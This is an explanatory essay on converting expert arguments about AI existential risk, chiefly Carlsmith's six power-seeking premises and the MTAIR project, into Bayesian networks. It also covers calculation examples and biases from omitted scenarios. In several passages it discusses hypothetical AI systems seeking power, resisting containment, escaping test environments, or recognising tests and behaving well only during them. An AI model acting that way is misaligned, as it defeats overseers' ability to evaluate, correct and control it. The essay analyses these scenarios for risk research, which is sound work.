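# Turning expert arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks: what is gained and what is lost

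## Risk arguments in prose and what a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the idea as a language for reasoning under uncertainty, and it has since spread to medical diagnosis, fault detection, actuarial work and intelligence analysis (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Experts on the dangers of advanced AI mostly argue in essays and reports, where reasons, hedges and analogies lead to a conclusion and occasionally a number. Several projects have tried to turn this prose into networks, including MTAIR, which drew expert arguments about AI as one large diagram.

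### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out one such argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and assigned a probability to each step. He starts from the premise that intelligent agents change the world on purpose, as humans have, so building agents much more intelligent than people is risky. The specific danger is that these agents might seek power and, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, actively resist efforts to contain them. Money, computing capacity, influence and staying switched on help with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a bad objective has a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who tries to take them away.

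The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining power would affect those objectives. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He then assessed six premises with a deadline of 2070, each assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

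| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
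| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column comes from multiplication. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and the rule extends to any number of steps. An argument whose stages must all come true is called a premise chain.

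Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building a system that passes Carlsmith's test with the difficulty of building one that would misbehave but still looks worth deploying. A system passes if it does not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives in use; how it would behave in situations that never arise does not matter. The 40% reflects doubts about both sides of the comparison. Strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might be quite effective, and a system that fakes good behaviour to reach deployment needs a fairly specific pattern of incentives.

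He gave shorter reasons for the other numbers. The 65% on premise 1 comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he hardly argued for in the report, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He left a 20% chance that the incentives would not be strong, mainly because specialised systems, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, might do the work instead. On premise 4, he expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar failures. He weighed this against the large number of developers, their uneven caution and the poor prospects for international coordination. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he thought it far from certain that harm on that scale would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the 95%.

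Quoting Carlsmith's 5% alone leaves out several caveats. The premises are worded too loosely for a prediction market to settle. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been considering. The product is also a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. He would have added a percentage point or two to account for that.

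In a March 2022 talk (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*), Carlsmith said that his numbers had gone up, "especially for premises two through five", and that the total was now above 10%. He gave no new figure for any single premise. He repeated the total in a note added to the report in May 2022 and in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, posted in 2023. Because the probabilities are multiplied, no single one need have changed much. For illustration, raising the four middle premises from 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 94, 47, 77 and 47% would bring the product to about 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, written in late 2025 before he joined the AI company, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the future of the human species, but he did not tie that figure to 2070 or to the six premises.

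### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each node in a Bayesian network is a variable, which in a risk argument is usually a claim that is either true or false. An arrow from one node to another marks direct dependence, and the first node is called a parent of the second. The arrows may not form loops, so following them never leads back to the starting node. Each node has a conditional probability table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. A node with two true-or-false parents has four rows, one with five has thirty-two, and one with no parents has a single row.

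These ingredients fix the probability of every complete combination of values. For variables X₁ to Xₙ,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

The rules of probability always allow a product like this if each variable is conditional on all the variables before it. Here each variable is conditional only on its parents. This assumes conditional independence, which means that once the values of a node's parents are known, no other variables give more information about that node, except those further down the arrows from it. Ten true-or-false variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and an unrestricted table needs 1,023 numbers (the last one follows, because they sum to one). If no node has more than three parents, the network needs at most eighty. But every missing arrow is a factual claim, and people can easily leave out an arrow without noticing that they have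 claimed anything.

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes. A modeller can draw an arrow from symptom to disease, fill in the table correctly and get correct probabilities. If the arrows do run from cause to effect, the modeller can also use the network to work out what an intervention would do. Observing a variable's value changes what one should believe about its causes as well as its effects. An intervention instead sets the value from outside, so the usual causes no longer determine it. The modeller therefore deletes the arrows into that node and leaves the probabilities of its causes unchanged. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = x).

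### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

The textbook example has three nodes, for rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Arrows run from rain to the sprinkler, because people seldom water a lawn in the rain, and from both rain and the sprinkler to the grass. The figures for rain and grass come from *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn prose arguments into networks. Rain has a probability of 20%. The grass is wet with probability 99% if it rains and the sprinkler runs, 80% with rain alone, 90% with the sprinkler alone and 1% with neither. Suppose the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it does not.

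| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the combination | Probability of wet grass given it | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.00198 |
| Yes | Off | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | 0.80 | 0.15840 |
| No | On | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.320 | 0.90 | 0.28800 |
| No | Off | 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.480 | 0.01 | 0.00480 |

To reason forwards, from causes to effect, we add up the last column. The sum is 0.45318, so the probability that the grass is wet is about 45%. This is the marginal probability of wet grass, averaged over every combination of weather and sprinkler states.

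Someone who sees wet grass can reason backwards to its likely cause. Only the last column now matters. The two rainy rows make up 0.16038 of the 0.45318 total, so the probability of rain rises from 20% to 35%. By the same calculation, the probability that the sprinkler is on rises from 32% to 64%. If the observer then hears the sprinkler running, only the two rows marked "On" remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.00198 ÷ 0.28998, or 0.7%. Most of that drop comes from the habit of not watering in the rain, since hearing the sprinkler without seeing the grass would put the probability of rain at 0.6%.

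Now suppose that a neighbour switches the sprinkler on without checking the weather. This removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler, so the probability of rain stays at 20% and the probability of wet grass is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 91.8%. If we only observe that the sprinkler is on, the probability of wet grass is similar, at 90.1%, but the probability of rain falls to 0.6%. Policy questions depend on this difference between intervening and observing. A developer's decision to sign a safety agreement may be evidence that the developer was already careful, but forcing a careless developer to sign provides no such evidence.

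This network has an arrow between every pair of nodes, so it involves no independence assumptions. Adding a fourth node, wet shoes, with a single arrow from wet grass, would introduce the assumption that, given that the grass is wet, whether it rained makes no difference to the probability that the shoes are wet. That assumption is wrong because rain also wets shoes directly, so the network would need an arrow from rain to wet shoes.

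### The premise chain as a network

Carlsmith's six premises already form a very simple network. The first node is "premise 1 holds", the next is "premises 1 and 2 both hold", and so on up to "all six hold", with an arrow from each node to the next. After the first node, every table has two rows. The entry is Carlsmith's number if the previous node is true and zero if it is false, because the premises cannot all hold if one of them has failed. The factorisation therefore reproduces his multiplication exactly and adds no assumptions.

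Even this skeleton gives a little more than a single total. Someone who thinks that people can already build APS systems can set the first node to true, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Learning about a later node also changes the probabilities of earlier ones. If someone learns that the fourth node is false, meaning that the trillion-dollar failures never came, the probability that the first three premises all held falls from 20.8% to 8.4% (0.208 × 0.35 ÷ 0.865).

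The zeros leave out everything that might happen after a premise fails. Carlsmith himself noted, for example, that developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or deploy dangerous systems that do not even look attractive, and that systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. A richer network would give each premise its own node and fill in the rows where earlier premises are false. If arrows run from every premise to all the later ones, this network requires 63 probabilities, of which Carlsmith supplied six.

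His appendix lets us calculate a seventh entry. There he recast the argument in three premises and put the probability that alignment is difficult at 35%, given only that APS systems are feasible. In the longer version, where this claim is premise 3, he gave it 40% if incentives are strong, and he gave strong incentives 80%. If x is the probability of premise 3 without strong incentives, then 0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x, so x is about 0.15. This fits his reason for lowering the figure to 35%, which was that a flawed system is less likely to look attractive to deploy without strong incentives. Someone would still have to supply the other 56 entries, and Jackson and colleagues count the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the main weaknesses of Bayesian networks.

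A richer network could also show common causes. Carlsmith gives poor coordination between countries and companies as a reason to expect reckless deployment, under premise 4, and as a reason attempts to correct the problem might fail, which bears on premise 5. The chain reflects coordination only through the probabilities assigned to those two premises. In a network, it could be a node with its own probability and arrows to both premises, so evidence about coordination would change both probabilities at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) favours networks partly because they can represent dependence between pathways and combine data with expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues add that modellers can revise the result as evidence arrives from capability tests, simulated attacks and real incidents. Feedback is harder to represent. Carlsmith describes accidents that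 lead to regulation, which changes what developers release, which changes the next accident. A Bayesian network can represent this loop only if the modeller splits it into separate nodes for successive periods.

### Two rival claims

Those who favour networks claim that formalising an argument exposes assumptions that prose leaves hidden. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists making assumptions clear among its reasons for using a network, and Carlsmith offered his numbers partly to make disagreement more productive. A later review of his report by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, shows how that can work even with a bare chain of premises. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises* that the probability they gave directly for the final outcome was 1%, against his original 5%. Their estimates for the individual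 premises show where they disagreed with him, which the overall figures alone do not. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises (80, 90 and 58%) and far lower ones to the last three (25, 5 and 40%), so the disagreement is mostly about what happens after someone has built dangerous systems.

Formal checking can also reveal small contradictions in an expert's estimates. Whenever Carlsmith's six premises all hold, so do the three in his appendix, so the shorter version must be at least as probable as the longer one. But his estimates give the shorter version a probability of 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 4.6%, and the longer one 5.1%. A reader of the prose would be unlikely to notice the discrepancy, though he rounded both figures to 5% and the difference is too small to matter at this level of precision.

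When an argument contains no numbers, what it leaves unstated is more often a premise. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case against fears of AI catastrophe and labels each premise explicit or implicit. In one sequence of nine premises, six are implicit, including the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. Stating this premise lets a critic challenge it, but Andreessen may not have been relying on it, and the translator may have added it to make the argument valid.

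That worry leads to the rival claim that formalising distorts the expert's reasoning. Experts reason from a mental model, an unwritten picture of how things work, and on this view prose conveys more of it than a set of true-or-false nodes can. Claims do shift when people restate them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's premises and warns that they are "not identical". His premise that aligned systems would be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones becomes the claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. That claim could be true even if alignment were easy, because somebody might not bother with it, so the 40% he gives his premise does not carry over. The AMTAIR chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* departs further from Carlsmith. Drawing on MTAIR, it credits him with six premises that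 are not those of his report, beginning with transformative AI this century at 80%. The six figures it lists multiply to 6.4%, but it gives the total as 5%.

Advocates also overstate how well a network handles uncertainty. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) correctly points out that modellers can build a network for a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas statistical methods would need a record of past cases. It also recommends networks because each node holds a probability distribution, which it says should prevent false precision. This gives little protection when a claim is either true or false, because a distribution over "true" and "false" is a single number, and 40% in a table is as precise as 40% in a sentence. The network shows doubt about the 40% only if the modeller adds a range around it.

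Some of this can be tested. The case for formalising would be stronger if experts who saw a network of their own argument recognised assumptions they had relied on but never written down, or if two people who disagreed could use a network to find a crux, a claim whose settlement would change at least one of their conclusions. An experiment in which people with a network judged more accurately than people without one would be even better evidence. The case would be weaker if several translators drew substantially different networks from the same text, if the answer depended on how many stages the modeller happened to divide the argument into, or if experts still rejected the answer after tracing where it came from.

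A mismatch between the network's answer and the expert's is hard to interpret. Multiplying the superforecasters' median for each premise gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. They may not have worked out what their views on the separate premises implied until the chain made it visible. Or the format may have led them to give numbers they did not really believe. Part of the gap may also come from multiplying medians, since the medians for different premises need not come from the same person. Choosing between these explanations would require the forecasters' reasons, or a test of the same method on questions with known answers.

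## Choosing the claims that become variables

A modeller starts building a network by choosing its nodes. Each node needs a fixed list of states that cover every possibility and do not overlap, such as "true" and "false". Someone who knew exactly how the future turned out should be able to say which state occurred. "The world's population will exceed ten billion in 2070" meets this standard. Few sentences in essays about AI risk do, so the modeller has to decide what the writer left open.

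### Making premise 3 true or false

Carlsmith assigned a 40% probability to his third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy.

"Much harder" needs a threshold. Difficulty could mean money, time, computing power or scientific insight, and the premise gives neither a unit nor a ratio. If the safe version costs 30% more and takes three months longer, a company in a close race might call that much harder, while a regulator might consider the difference small.

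The premise also needs a date. "By 2070" works for an event, but difficulty can change over time. If people first build APS systems in 2045 and find an easy way to make them safe in 2055, the premise is true for ten years and then false. Carlsmith says that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but progress in 2055 would not undo damage done in 2050.

The translator must also decide whose attempts to build a safe system matter, because the premise does not specify this. A task that is manageable for the best-funded laboratory may be out of reach for the tenth company to copy its work. The translator must then decide what counts as an attempt to gain power. Carlsmith's examples range from an AI making backup copies of itself to an AI taking control of factories. He accepts that some unintended power-seeking would be fairly harmless, such as a police robot pinning down the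 wrong person but otherwise following human instructions. He chooses not to narrow the definition, so on a literal reading one such mistake is enough for a system to fail the test.

Carlsmith words the premise in two ways. At the start of his report, safe systems must not seek power in unintended ways on "any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". When he assigns the 40% probability, they must be "practically PS-aligned" (PS means power-seeking), which covers every input they actually receive, including during testing. A system that once tries to escape its test environment and then behaves well for decades could pass the first standard and fail the second. He probably did not intend the difference, but anyone turning the premise into a variable has to pick one version.

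Dropping the word "practically" would matter much more. A fully PS-aligned system, in Carlsmith's terms, would not seek power in unintended ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. He expects full alignment to be very difficult. He finds practical alignment harder to judge because it depends on how a system's objectives interact with its abilities and circumstances. The same system might be practically aligned under close monitoring with no internet connection, but not with access to a bank account. The node's probability therefore depends on both the technology and how carefully people will use it. A node about full alignment would presumably have a probability well above 40%.

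Suppose the translator settles all this and writes: "Five years after the first APS system, the cheapest one that causes no power-seeking incident with over $10 million in damage costs at least twice as much to build as the cheapest one that causes such incidents but that customers would buy." This claim is precise enough to be true or false, but it would be false at a cost ratio of 1.9, where the danger would be almost the same as at 2. Carlsmith encourages others to write more precise premises but warns that these can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios".

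Extra states can recover some of what a threshold discards. The node might have the states "no harder", "somewhat harder" and "much harder". If the first two premises hold, Carlsmith's numbers give a 26% chance (0.40 × 0.65) that alignment is much harder and trillion-dollar failures follow. If "somewhat harder" had a probability of 30%, and such failures followed in a fifth of those cases, it would add another 6 percentage points. The 30% and the one-fifth are only illustrative, but Carlsmith's chain has no term for either. Each extra state also adds rows to the table of every node that this one points to, and an expert has to fill them in.

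Vague wording does less harm when one person supplies all the numbers. Carlsmith points out that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, whereas someone working alone can stick to one interpretation. He considers the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment less ambiguous than the premises. If he is right, averaging several experts' numbers at each intermediate node may combine answers to different questions, even when their overall estimates are comparable.

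The final premise is that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a term that is also hard to define. One definition is a drastic fall in the expected value of the future. Carlsmith notes that on this definition, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe, even though nothing would have happened to anyone.

### Mapping the debate

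Carlsmith wrote a single argument with numbered steps, but translators who started from a whole literature had to find the claims first. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of the claims that people in their field disagreed about. One box represents the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent with goals, and another the question of whether current machine-learning methods will scale to human level. Arrows connect the possible answers to research approaches and to scenarios in which things go wrong.

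Drawing the boxes made Cottier and Shah notice that some terms had more than one meaning. In some parts of their diagram, "alignment" means getting an AI to reliably do what its overseer intends, and in others it means only getting the AI to try. A well-meaning system that misunderstands its instructions is aligned only in the second sense, so two people could agree on every fact about that system and still disagree about whether it is aligned. They defined "AGI" as a system that matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks, whether or not it has goals of its own, but noted that their colleagues usually meant a system that does have goals.

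Researchers had long debated whether AI progress would be "discontinuous", meaning that it would jump suddenly and leave little time to correct mistakes. Cottier and Shah also split this question in two, separating a jump up to AGI from a jump after it, because the likely causes differ. A new algorithm or a large increase in computing power could produce the first, while the second would most likely come from an AI improving itself. They found that published work had not clearly distinguished the two. Someone can consistently expect one jump and not the other, and a single "discontinuity" node could not represent that position.

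The diagram included a box for "convergent rationality", the idea that a sufficiently capable AI will end up planning and pursuing goals whatever its original design. Many arguments had relied on this assumption without stating it, and as far as Cottier and Shah knew, the researcher David Krueger had only recently given it a name. They were unsure whether it described a property of AI systems or just a way in which people like to describe them. Giving the assumption its own box makes that question much easier to raise.

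Cottier and Shah deliberately left out important premises that their colleagues did not dispute, such as the claim that human values are complex. That choice suits a map of disagreements but makes it a poor basis for estimating probabilities. A premise that everyone in a field accepts can still be false, and if it has no node, nobody assigns it a probability below 100%.

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to turn this diagram into a quantitative model. Cottier joined a team that included Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. They built the model in Analytica, a commercial program, and grouped its nodes into modules. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence (broadly, very capable general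 AI) and the speed of progress. Other modules cover "learned optimisation", in which training produces a system that pursues its own objective, and the effect of safety research. According to *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the model's main outputs are the ways things could go wrong, which at the top level are a takeover by misaligned AI and a more gradual loss of control.

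The team gave disputed claims their own nodes so that users could enter their own answers and see the effects. For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent. The answer affects how plausible it is that an AI would try to modify itself or design a successor. People also disagree about whether it could succeed, and both the attempt and its success affect how fast progress might become. Two people who disagree about the speed of progress can use the map to check whether that is because they disagree about agency.

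The project produced much more structure than numbers. While it was running, Englander wrote that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes software that can hold probability estimates, not a finished set of them. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), Valentin Jakob Meyer presented the AMTAIR system as a way to automate this kind of modelling.

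Part of the delay came from problems the team found with its own questions. Asking experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is unhelpful if they understand the term differently or reject it. Learned optimisation was even harder to ask about, because researchers who worried about it defined it in different ways, and those who did not worry about it often knew too little about the term to answer. A survey would mostly have collected the views of people who were already concerned.

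The team therefore tried a method from anthropology called pile sorting. A participant receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the choices aloud. Participants may copy a card that belongs in two groups or write a new card for something missing. This shows how an expert divides up the subject without a ready-made diagram, before anyone asks for a probability. When the team described the method, they had tried it only among themselves and had found no clear way to present the results other than long written discussion. They also thought the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers added to it.

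### Arguments that do not share concepts

In 2023 members of MTAIR published an interactive quantitative model. They took its structure from Carlsmith's report, whose premises were already ordered, and let users enter their own values for six probabilities and compare the results with those of the report's reviewers.

Their list adds a claim that Carlsmith left implicit between premises 3 and 4, which is that people will build and deploy misaligned AI systems despite the difficulty of making them safe. Someone who thinks companies would keep dangerous systems off the market can identify this as the claim they reject. But the list also changes premise 4. Carlsmith's version requires AI systems to do over a trillion dollars of damage, while the new one requires them to be capable of causing a large global catastrophe. A system can have that capability and never cause a catastrophe, so a user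 who answers the new question is giving a probability for a different claim from the one Carlsmith put at 65%.

The model has no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. They might have definite views on AI risk, but a network built from his premises cannot represent those views.

Combining Carlsmith's argument with others was even harder. The MTAIR members noted that, by some counts, the field contains as many as five partly overlapping worldviews, whose proponents worry about different threats and often use incompatible concepts. Counting the arguments for a conclusion does not work either, because many of them rest on the same assumptions.

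One argument for AI risk is that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines might come to dominate humans. This argument doesn't involve deployment decisions or trillion-dollar accidents, so it doesn't belong under any one of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but weak, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate, and because people can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. An expert might still give the comparison a lot of weight, and a modeller would then have to represent it somewhere in the network.

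The 2023 model puts broad arguments outside the chain. Users rate how strongly these arguments support the risk, then choose how much they should count relative to the Carlsmith calculation. If the chain gives 5%, the broad arguments give 20%, and the user counts the chain three times as heavily, a simple weighted average is 8.75%. The model combines the two kinds of argument only in this final number. If someone learns that alignment is easier than expected, the chain's output falls, but the rating for the broad arguments stays the same unless the user changes it too.

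The outcome a modeller starts from also affects which claims they list. Carlsmith starts from catastrophe and lists what must happen to bring it about. Nate Soares, a researcher who considers catastrophe the default, lists what must go right to avoid it. The MTAIR members worried that a list of requirements for survival leaves out muddling through, where people avoid disaster in ways nobody planned. A list of requirements for catastrophe can just as easily leave out an unplanned disaster. The MTAIR members thought modellers should be uncertain about which approach to use, but by 2023 they had built only the version that starts from catastrophe.

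### Scenarios that nobody lists

Missing claims might do little harm if people allowed for them when giving probabilities. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that groups the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, and the full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems".

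*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start. They estimated how many of the delays were due to each branch of a tree of possible causes. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three branches missing. Both groups were warned that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. If people who saw the shorter tree had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added to "all other problems" the share that the full-tree group gave those branches.

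| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

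People reassigned most of the removed branches' share of failures to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the first shortened tree attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, though their figures show the mechanics doing a little better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions, though they still did not adjust completely.

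These numbers measure consistency between groups. The experimenters did not compare the answers with records of real breakdowns, so the full-tree group could have been wrong too. The task also differs from judging an AI network because the shares had to add up to 100, so any share missing from "all other problems" had to go to another branch. In a second experiment, which is a closer parallel, people who saw a shortened tree judged it less likely that the car would fail to start at all. In the same way, an expert looking at a network with few routes to catastrophe might give too low a probability of catastrophe.

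Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure which causes belong under "other" (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). These explanations suggest different precautions for AI networks. If people fail to think of missing causes, asking them to name some before giving a number should help. If they trust whoever drew the tree, a polished diagram from a respected research group could make the problem worse.

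Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a fault tree, or to some of its branches, changed people's judgements only slightly, but presenting one branch as two made that cause seem more important. A modeller who splits AI takeover into "sudden" and "gradual" but leaves deliberate misuse as a single node might therefore raise experts' estimates for takeover without giving them any new evidence.

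Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general account of such effects. In this theory, people judge the probability of a description, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

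If A is a general description and A₁ and A₂ are cases that together make it up without overlapping, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

"Homicide" may have less support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler call listing the cases "unpacking".

Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it does not" a support of 9, which gives a judged probability of 10%. If listing several kinds of catastrophe raises the first figure to 1.5, the probability rises to 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 14%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. If we instead list ways people might prevent a catastrophe, and this raises the second figure to 12, the probability falls to 1 ÷ 13, or about 8%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the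 alternative lowers it.

They also found that estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole by a wider margin when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Participants in the car experiment estimated frequencies (how many delays out of 100) and still made large errors. People normally state forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe as a single probability, so those forecasts may be more vulnerable to this effect.

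The longer list doesn't necessarily give the better answer. It can remind people of real dangers they would otherwise forget, but it can also make remote dangers seem more likely than they are. To measure how much the wording matters, a modeller could ask some experts about "catastrophe" and others about a list of ways it could happen, then compare their answers.

Those who favour networks can reply that prose also leaves scenarios out, and that a written list at least lets readers look for gaps. A reader of Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* pointed out that all its hypotheses seemed to concern accidents with AI. The diagram did not cover people deliberately misusing AI, or AI raising other dangers such as the risk of nuclear war. The reader thought this narrower scope was reasonable, but the comment made it clear to other readers.

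MTAIR's two top-level outcomes were still takeover by misaligned AI and loss of control, even after the gap had been noticed. Readers also have to think of a scenario before they can notice that it is missing, and most people in the car experiment barely allowed for the missing branches even with "all other problems" printed in front of them. A reviewer would probably do better to list possible routes to catastrophe before looking at the diagram, then compare the list with it.

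## Turning reasons into arrows

After choosing the nodes, the modeller decides which ones to connect with arrows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* mentions two ways to do this, looking for patterns in data and asking experts. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so the arrows have to come from experts or from the reasons in their writing. Writers signal those reasons with words such as "because", "which suggests" and "unless", and the modeller has to translate each one differently.

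### Causes and evidence

An expert might make two claims about AI developers: "Companies will release unsafe systems because they are racing each other" and "Companies have shortened their safety tests, which suggests that they are racing each other". Racing is the reason in the first claim and the conclusion in the second, but it is the cause in both, so the modeller normally draws one arrow from racing to unsafe releases and another from racing to shorter tests.

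*Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments* (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, mainly at Utrecht University, 2018) gives a rule for choosing the direction of arrows when translating arguments about criminal cases. It separates causal steps ("fire causes smoke") from evidential steps ("smoke is evidence of fire"). An arrow keeps the direction of a causal step and reverses the direction of an evidential one, so both examples produce an arrow from fire to smoke. Grammar doesn't settle which kind of step a writer has taken, so the translator has to know something about the subject. In "There must be a fire, because I can see smoke", for example, "because" introduces evidence of the fire rather than its cause.

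The direction of the arrows matters more with three nodes than with two, where either direction can give the right probabilities. Suppose an AI system behaves well in all its safety tests. It may have safe goals, or it may recognise tests and behave well only during them. Under the rule, an arrow runs from each explanation to the good behaviour. A translator who followed the order of the reasoning, from the behaviour to its explanations, would draw both arrows the other way. The explanations would then be independent once the behaviour was known, so learning that the system recognises tests would not change the probability that its goals are safe. Wieten, Bex and colleagues, in *Information Graphs and Their Use for Bayesian Network Graph Construction*, give this as a reason not to draw arrows in the direction of the inference.

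Mixing the two kinds of step can also produce bad arguments. A smoke machine causes smoke, and smoke is evidence of fire, but a smoke machine is not evidence of fire. Pearl pointed out this problem, and the Utrecht rules forbid an evidential step straight after a causal one if the two steps involve rival causes. An AI version would be to argue that training a system on the test questions makes it pass, and passing is evidence of safety, so training on the test questions is evidence of safety.

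### Chains, common causes and common effects

Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inferences, explains in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* that all networks combine three basic patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Relation between the outer nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Racing → shorter tests → missed faults | Related, but independent once the middle node is known |
| Common cause | Higher spending ← racing → shorter tests | Related, but independent once the middle node is known |
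| Common effect | Safe goals → good test behaviour ← recognises tests | Independent, but related once the middle node is known |

Counting reasons separately can overstate the evidence when they share a common cause. Pilditch retells a story in which someone offers Abraham Lincoln a second report as confirmation of a first. Lincoln replies that it adds nothing if both are the same story passed on through two channels. Suppose a claim has a probability of 20%, and a report of it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 43%, and a second, independent report raises it to 69%. If the second repeats the first, the probability stays at 43%. Similarly, when experts all rely on the same forecast of computing costs, each additional opinion may add little evidence.

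When two causes share an observed effect, learning that one is present can lower the probability of the other, which is called explaining away. Suppose the system that behaves well in tests has a 50% chance of having safe goals and, independently, a 30% chance of recognising tests.

| Safe goals | Recognises tests | Probability of good behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Yes | No | 95% |
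| No | Yes | 90% |
| No | No | 30% |

Seeing good behaviour raises the probability of safe goals from 50% to 66% and the probability that the system recognises tests from 30% to 39%. If the testers then find that the system does recognise tests, the probability of safe goals falls to 51%, but if they rule this out, it rises to 76%.

For two causes A and C that are independent beforehand, and an effect E that has occurred, learning A lowers the probability of C if

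P(E | A, C) × P(E | not A, not C) < P(E | A, not C) × P(E | not A, C).

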